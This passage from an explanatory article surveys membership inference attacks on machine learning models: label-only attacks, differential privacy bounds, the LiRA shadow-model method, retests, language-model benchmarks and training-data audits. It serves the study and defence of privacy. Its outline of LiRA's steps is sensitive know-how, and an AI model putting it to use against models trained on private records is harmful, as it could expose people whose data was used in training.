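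Their attack queries the target once per record, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed that an attacker who sends more queries can do far better. They randomly altered each record many times and counted how often the predicted label stayed the same. The label tends to change less often for records the model classifies with high confidence, so the count can replace the missing probability. With 10,000 queries per record, this attack was 87.4 percent accurate on shopping data, compared with 86.1 percent for an attack that used the full prediction vector and 67.1 percent for the trivial rule. The full-vector attack was more accurate on hospital records (84.0 percent against 80.3) and Bangkok locations (92.6 percent against 89.2).

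So many queries may attract attention, but fewer also work. On CIFAR-10, a related attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label matched attacks using the full vector with about 2,500 queries, costing roughly 25 cents per image. *OSLO* (2024) criticises these attacks for needing many queries and for finding few members when the attacker can tolerate very few false alarms. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) describes an extension of the approach to language models that reveal only the text they generate.

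The result undermines every defence that changes the probabilities but not the label, including top-k output, rounding and temperature. Choquette-Choo and colleagues demonstrated this on MemGuard, a later defence that disguises the probabilities. MemGuard reduced the ordinary attack's accuracy to 50 percent on all the datasets above but had no effect on the label-only attack. Among the defences they tried, only strong L2 regularization and training with differential privacy consistently reduced leakage. Both lowered test accuracy, though starting from a model pretrained on other images recovered much of the lost accuracy.

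### What differential privacy guarantees

Shokri and colleagues did not test differential privacy, but they state that it protects against their attack by construction. It guarantees that if two training sets differ in one record, then for any group of possible models, the probability that training produces a model in that group differs between the two sets by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the record has no influence, and larger values of ε allow more influence.

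A membership inference attack uses a trained model to label a record "member" or "non-member". If the model was trained with ε-differential privacy, the attack is at most e^ε times as likely to answer "member" when the record was in the training data as when it was not. Its true-positive rate is therefore at most e^ε times its false-positive rate. Membership advantage is the difference between these rates, so it is at most (e^ε − 1) times the false-positive rate. Since that rate cannot exceed 1, the advantage is at most e^ε − 1, a bound that Yeom and colleagues proved. The bound reaches 1, the advantage of a perfect attack, when ε is about 0.69, so it does not limit attacks at larger values of ε.

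*That which we call private* (2019) tightened the bound, limiting the advantage to 1 − e^−ε. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) tightened it again by applying the same reasoning to the answer "non-member". The resulting bound is (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1), where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the guarantee fails. With δ at 0, an ε of 0.1 limits the advantage to 0.05, an ε of 1 to 0.46, and an ε of 2 to 0.76. The attack on Google's 100-class shopping model had an advantage of about 0.92, so ruling out an attack that successful would require an ε below about 3.2.

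Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding Membership Inference*, showed that this bound is tight, and *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) confirms that some attacks reach it. A better proof therefore can't lower the bound, and further progress has to come from changing the conditions the attacker faces. Thudi and colleagues suggest that an owner with plenty of data train on a random part of it. Each candidate record is then less likely to be a member, which lowers the precision that any attack can achieve.

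All these bounds on advantage assume that members and non-members are independent draws from one population. Humphries and colleagues point out that a model might be trained only on one hospital's patients, who differ from patients elsewhere. Differential privacy hides the effect of one patient but not what the patients have in common. When the researchers split data into artificial clusters and drew members from one and non-members from the other, existing attacks could identify members perfectly despite differentially private training. They stress that this is not a flaw in differential privacy, which is not meant to hide such patterns. Even so, such an attack could reveal which hospital treated a patient.

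In practice, differential privacy often protects training data much better than its bounds guarantee. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each record can move the model at every training step and then adds random noise. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) compares it on CIFAR-10 with five defences that offer no guarantee. The DP-SGD model had an ε above 100 million, which guarantees nothing. Yet at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, attacks found at least 5.5 times as many members in models with the other defences as in the DP-SGD model, at similar test accuracy. *DIME* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators trained on 1,000 photographs of faces. At ε values of 1, 4 and 10, all five attacks fell almost to chance, even though the bound at ε = 10 would allow a nearly perfect attack.

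## How later research tested the attack

### When members are rare

The 2017 paper's best result against a commercial model was on Google's 100-class shopping model, where the attack found 99.4 percent of members and wrongly flagged about 6.9 percent of non-members. Half of the tested records were members, which gave a precision of 0.935. If an attacker instead tested 10,000 shoppers, of whom only 100 were members, the attack would find 99 of the members but also flag about 684 non-members. Only about 13 percent of the flagged shoppers would then have been in the training data. For the Bangkok model, where the attack flagged 47 percent of non-members, the same calculation gives about 2 percent.

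The base rate, which is the share of members among the tested records, depends on whom the attacker tests. It may be near one half for patients of the hospital that trained the model, and far lower for residents of the whole city. Shokri and colleagues chose an even split to make the attacker's uncertainty as large as possible. An even split is fair for comparing attacks, but it doesn't predict how often a flagged record would be a member. At a base rate of 1 percent and the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1 percent for nine in ten flagged records to be members.

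### What average accuracy hides

An attack can also have a respectable average accuracy without confidently identifying anyone. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two imaginary attacks. The first is always right about a known 0.1 percent of users and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05 percent of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously breaches a few people's privacy, while the second is practically useless.

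A real attack showed the same problem. The loss attack of Yeom and colleagues was right about 60 percent of the time on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a test accuracy of 92 percent. Carlini and colleagues then looked at the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss, which are the attack's most confident member predictions, and found that only 48 percent were members. The 1 percent with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack could therefore identify some non-members but could not reliably identify members, because an easy image gets a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

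"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" (Carlini et al., 2022) recommends reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 percent. Earlier papers' results often implied false-positive rates between 3 and 40 percent, which it considers too high for an attack to be useful in practice. The best Google experiment had a rate of 6.9 percent, which is within that range.

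### A separate test for each record

Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA, the Likelihood Ratio Attack, to do well on this measure. Like the 2017 attack, it trains shadow models, but it uses them to estimate how hard each record is for a model to fit.

1. Train shadow models, usually 256, on random halves of a dataset, so that half of the models train on any given record and half do not.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence *p* in the record's true label, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
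3. Fit one bell curve (a Gaussian) to the values from models that trained on the record and another to the values from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean and a variance.
4. Query the target and convert its confidence in the same way. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve. If this likelihood ratio exceeds a chosen cut-off, call the record a member.

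In an invented example, the target gives a picture's true label a confidence of 0.99, which converts to about 4.6. For a hard picture, the "out" curve might have a mean of 2 and the "in" curve a mean of 5, both with a variance of 1. The ratio is then about 27, which is strong evidence of membership. For an easy picture with an "out" mean of 6, an "in" mean of 6.5 and the same variance, the ratio is about 0.4, which is mild evidence against membership. The 2017 attack would treat the two pictures alike if they had the same label and prediction vector.

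The bell curves also let an attacker estimate very low false-positive rates, because a fitted curve extends beyond the observed values. Counting how many of the 128 "out" models gave a value as high as the target's cannot measure a rate as low as 0.1 percent. The estimate depends on the curve having the right shape, which is why the conversion in step 2 matters.

An offline version of the attack avoids training new models for every new record. It fits only the "out" curve and checks whether the target's confidence is unusually high. On CIFAR-10, it identified 7.1 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the full attack. In a separate experiment, the offline attack worked equally well whether or not the shadow models' data overlapped with the target's.

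### The 2017 attack, tested again

Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on networks that generalised much better than those in the 2017 paper. Test accuracy had risen from 20 percent to about 60 percent on CIFAR-100, and from 60 percent to above 90 percent on CIFAR-10. The comparison included an attack by Yunhui Long and colleagues that makes confident guesses only about unusual records.

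| Attack | CIFAR-10: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-100: members found at 0.1% false positives | CIFAR-10: average accuracy | CIFAR-100: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (loss) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 0.3% | 1.6% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| LiRA | 8.4% | 27.6% | 63.8% | 82.6% |

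The original attack did better than guessing, which would find 0.1 percent of members, but only slightly better on CIFAR-10. It also had an advantage, because its shadow models could train on some of the target's data. Long and colleagues' attack had the lowest average accuracy in the table but found several times as many members as the original attack.

The retest changed both the models and the measure of success, so its results do not show that the 2017 measurements were wrong. The attack looks much weaker in the retest partly because the models were better. On the original, heavily overfitted CIFAR-100 networks, the attack's precision of 0.97 with nearly full recall means a false-positive rate of about 3 percent.

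LiRA also showed that overfitting only partly explains a model's vulnerability. More overfitted models were generally easier to attack, but the share of members LiRA found differed a hundredfold between some models with identical train-test gaps. Unusual records were the easiest to detect. When the researchers added 1,000 images to the CIFAR-10 training data, those with deliberately wrong labels were much easier to detect than ordinary ones. An attack's average success over all records can therefore be low even when a few people are easy to identify as members.

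Carlini and colleagues left the 2017 paper's Purchase (shopping) and Texas (hospital) datasets out of their main results. They call them "toy datasets", too simple to teach general lessons about privacy, and encourage other researchers to omit them. In their appendix, the LiRA attack identified 4.1 percent of members on Purchase and 33.2 percent on Texas at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The Texas figure is higher than the one for CIFAR-100, which shows that models trained on simple data can still be vulnerable. Omitting these datasets is reasonable when studying how large neural networks memorise, but for a hospital that trains a small model on its own discharge records, the Texas data may be a closer guide than image datasets such as CIFAR-100.

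### Is LiRA overrated too?

Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that tests of LiRA have also overstated how well it works. Their baseline CIFAR-10 models, which copy the original set-up, were 99.9 percent accurate on training images and 93.6 percent on new ones. Loss differed much more widely, with the average on new images 71 times that on training images. The models were far more confident about the images they had trained on, and LiRA exploits this confidence.

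They retrained the models with more varied distortions of the training images, stronger regularization, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On CIFAR-10, LiRA's detection rate at 0.1 percent false positives fell from 10.3 to 2.7 percent, while test accuracy rose slightly. On Purchase with 100 classes, dropout and stronger regularization cut the detection rate from 4.5 to 0.8 percent, and test accuracy fell from 94.9 to 93.2 percent. A variant of LiRA that uses the same variance for every record still detected 3.5 percent of members on CIFAR-10, so the 2.7 percent figure slightly exaggerates the protection.

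Jebreel and colleagues also object that evaluators usually set the cut-off with the target's own membership labels, which an outsider does not have. An outsider has to take the cut-off from shadow models, and it may not suit the target. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with cut-offs taken from shadow models, aiming at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. In the last row, the model started from a network already trained on a large public image collection.

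| CIFAR-10 model | Members found | Precision, 50% base rate | Precision, 10% base rate | Precision, 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.2% | 99% | 92% | 51% |
| Less overfitting | 2.8% | 95% | 73% | 22% |
| Less overfitting, pretrained | 0.6% | 84% | 37% | 5% |

A stricter cut-off makes positive answers more reliable, but it is hard to set. When the researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001 percent on the less overfitted models, the actual rate averaged 0.033 percent and varied widely from model to model. Precision was about 67 percent when 1 percent of the records tested were members, and the attack found only 0.2 percent of members.

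The records that LiRA flags also change from run to run. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random choices, the strict cut-off flagged 4,833 CIFAR-10 images at least once but only 367 every time. The ranking of all the images by risk changed much less, so Jebreel and colleagues consider LiRA better suited to ranking records than to singling out a few.

These results don't make a leaky model safe. At a 1 percent base rate, a precision of 22 percent means that a flagged person is 22 times as likely to be a member as before the test. The researchers acknowledge that such results can give an attacker targets for further investigation. They also warn that scarce or unbalanced data can bring overfitting back, and a clinic with a few hundred patients may have that problem. Their conclusion that well-trained models leak little is convincing for the image and shopping models they tested, but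 it depends on the owner having enough data and skill to train such a model.

### Language models and a flawed test

A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of text, in a sequence. Text from the training data tends to get higher probabilities, so attackers can use them much as Shokri and colleagues used prediction vectors. Most attacks on large language models don't use shadow models, because training even one large model is expensive.

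Researchers usually evaluate these attacks by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. AUC equals the chance that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Like average accuracy, AUC can hide how an attack performs at low false-positive rates.

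In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) counted at least 10 new attacks on language models in 2024 alone, and several papers reported high AUCs. But the developers of most commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were members. They typically treated older texts from popular sources as members and texts published after the model's training cut-off as non-members.

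Meeus and colleagues showed that members and non-members were easy to tell apart without querying a language model. They trained a classifier that only counts words. On WikiMIA, a popular test set of Wikipedia excerpts, its AUC was 0.99, and its most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023". The attack introduced with WikiMIA, which does query a language model, had an AUC of 0.74.

Comparing books with similar original publication dates did not solve the problem. Meeus and other colleagues had done this in an earlier study, but Project Gutenberg had put some of the books online later than others, and the word counter detected changes in the site's standard text. It still had an AUC of 0.89 after the researchers removed the first and last tenth of every book.

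The older attacks and five recent ones did little or no better than chance when tested instead on random splits of a model's real training collection. Even that test is imperfect, because an online article outside the training data may share long passages with one inside it, which makes it unclear what "non-member" means.

### Stronger attacks on language models

Near-chance results could mean that language models reveal little about their training data, or that attacks without shadow models are too weak to detect the leakage. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA, which uses shadow models. They trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on random samples of web text, so members and non-members came from the same source.

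With one pass over the data and a standard ratio of data to model size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The AUC for the largest model was only 0.553. Repeating data raised the AUC for a model with 44 million parameters from 0.620 after one pass over its full dataset to 0.744 after two passes over half of it, with the same amount of text processed in both cases.

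Hayes and colleagues found that an attack can identify training texts that a model is very unlikely to reproduce. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest against a model with 140 million parameters, 713 were in its training data, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of them with meaningful probability. For the text easiest to extract, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90 percent chance of success.

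*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, October 2026) reports the most informative experiment so far. It used OLMo 2 1B, a language model for which the Allen Institute for AI released the training data and their exact order. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. For comparison, they used the institute's released model, which had never trained on the chosen documents.

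The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. The model had not been trained on either document in a pair before, and it then trained once on one of them. Comparing the new model with its twin gave an AUC of 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, however, the comparison identified only 3.8 percent of members, and a refined version identified 8.8 percent. If 5 percent of the tested documents were members, 17 percent of the documents flagged by the simpler test would be members.

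No real attacker has such a closely matched comparison model. A model trained on the same data in a different order worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.745, but an attacker can train one only if the training recipe is public. Without any comparison model, the best AUC was 0.566.

The averages combine very different results for different kinds of text. With the twin and a separate cut-off for each source, the attack found 52 percent of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5 percent of full scientific papers. Repetition again increased detection, which rose to 79 percent for papers that the model trained on eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

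Other 2026 studies found broadly similar results. *CheckMIABench* (2026) found no attack with an AUC significantly above 0.5 on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of 18 attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68 on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect than other text.

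Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, report a much higher average AUC of 0.873. The attacker asks a model four multiple-choice questions about each text and counts the right answers. But the researchers first fine-tuned the models on the member texts, giving already trained models extra training on a small dataset. The result should concern companies that fine-tune on private records, and it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could find one document among the trillions of tokens in a model's original training data.

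### Audits and disputes

Membership inference has become a routine way to measure privacy. Carlini and colleagues call it by far the most common technique for auditing trained models. Public software libraries let owners run the attacks on their own models, and researchers also use them to check whether a model has "unlearned" data that its owner wanted to remove. Jebreel and colleagues note that some standards bodies now classify the attacks as a threat to the confidentiality of training data.

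A failed attack doesn't show that a model is safe, because a better attack may succeed. LiRA, a later attack, identified 8.4 percent of the training examples of a CIFAR-10 model that had seemed almost private under the 2017 attack.

Auditors can also use an attack to catch a false claim of differential privacy. At an ε of 1 (taking δ as 0), no attack can find more than about 0.27 percent of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. If an attack reliably found 8.4 percent at the same rate, the true ε would be at least 4.4, and either the training software would have to be faulty or the claimed ε wrong.

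Much recent work instead tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted text or on the questions of a benchmark used to test it. *Excess Separability* (2026), which deals with benchmark questions, points out that evidence about a whole collection is easier to obtain than evidence about one document. Banaei and colleagues quantified this. When they used the twin for comparison, 13 matched pairs of documents gave an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model had trained on the collection, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. When they had only an earlier public version of the model for comparison, they needed 87 pairs.

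The title of a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues states one objection: *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove That a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (cited in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, 2026). The OLMo experiment illustrates one difficulty. Scientific papers that the researchers had withheld also became more probable under the new model, because it had trained on similar papers. This increase was nearly twice as large as the extra effect of training on a particular paper. An author without matched non-members for comparison could easily mistake the general increase for the effect of training on their own papers, and testing more papers would not correct the error.

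A publisher can prepare better evidence in advance. Meeus and colleagues suggest testing attacks by inserting randomly generated sequences into training text, and the same idea could work in a dispute. The publisher would hide one random sequence in its web pages and keep many others private. If a model later gave the published sequence a higher probability than almost all the private ones, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance. The sequence would probably have to appear many times, because a single exposure affects a model so little.
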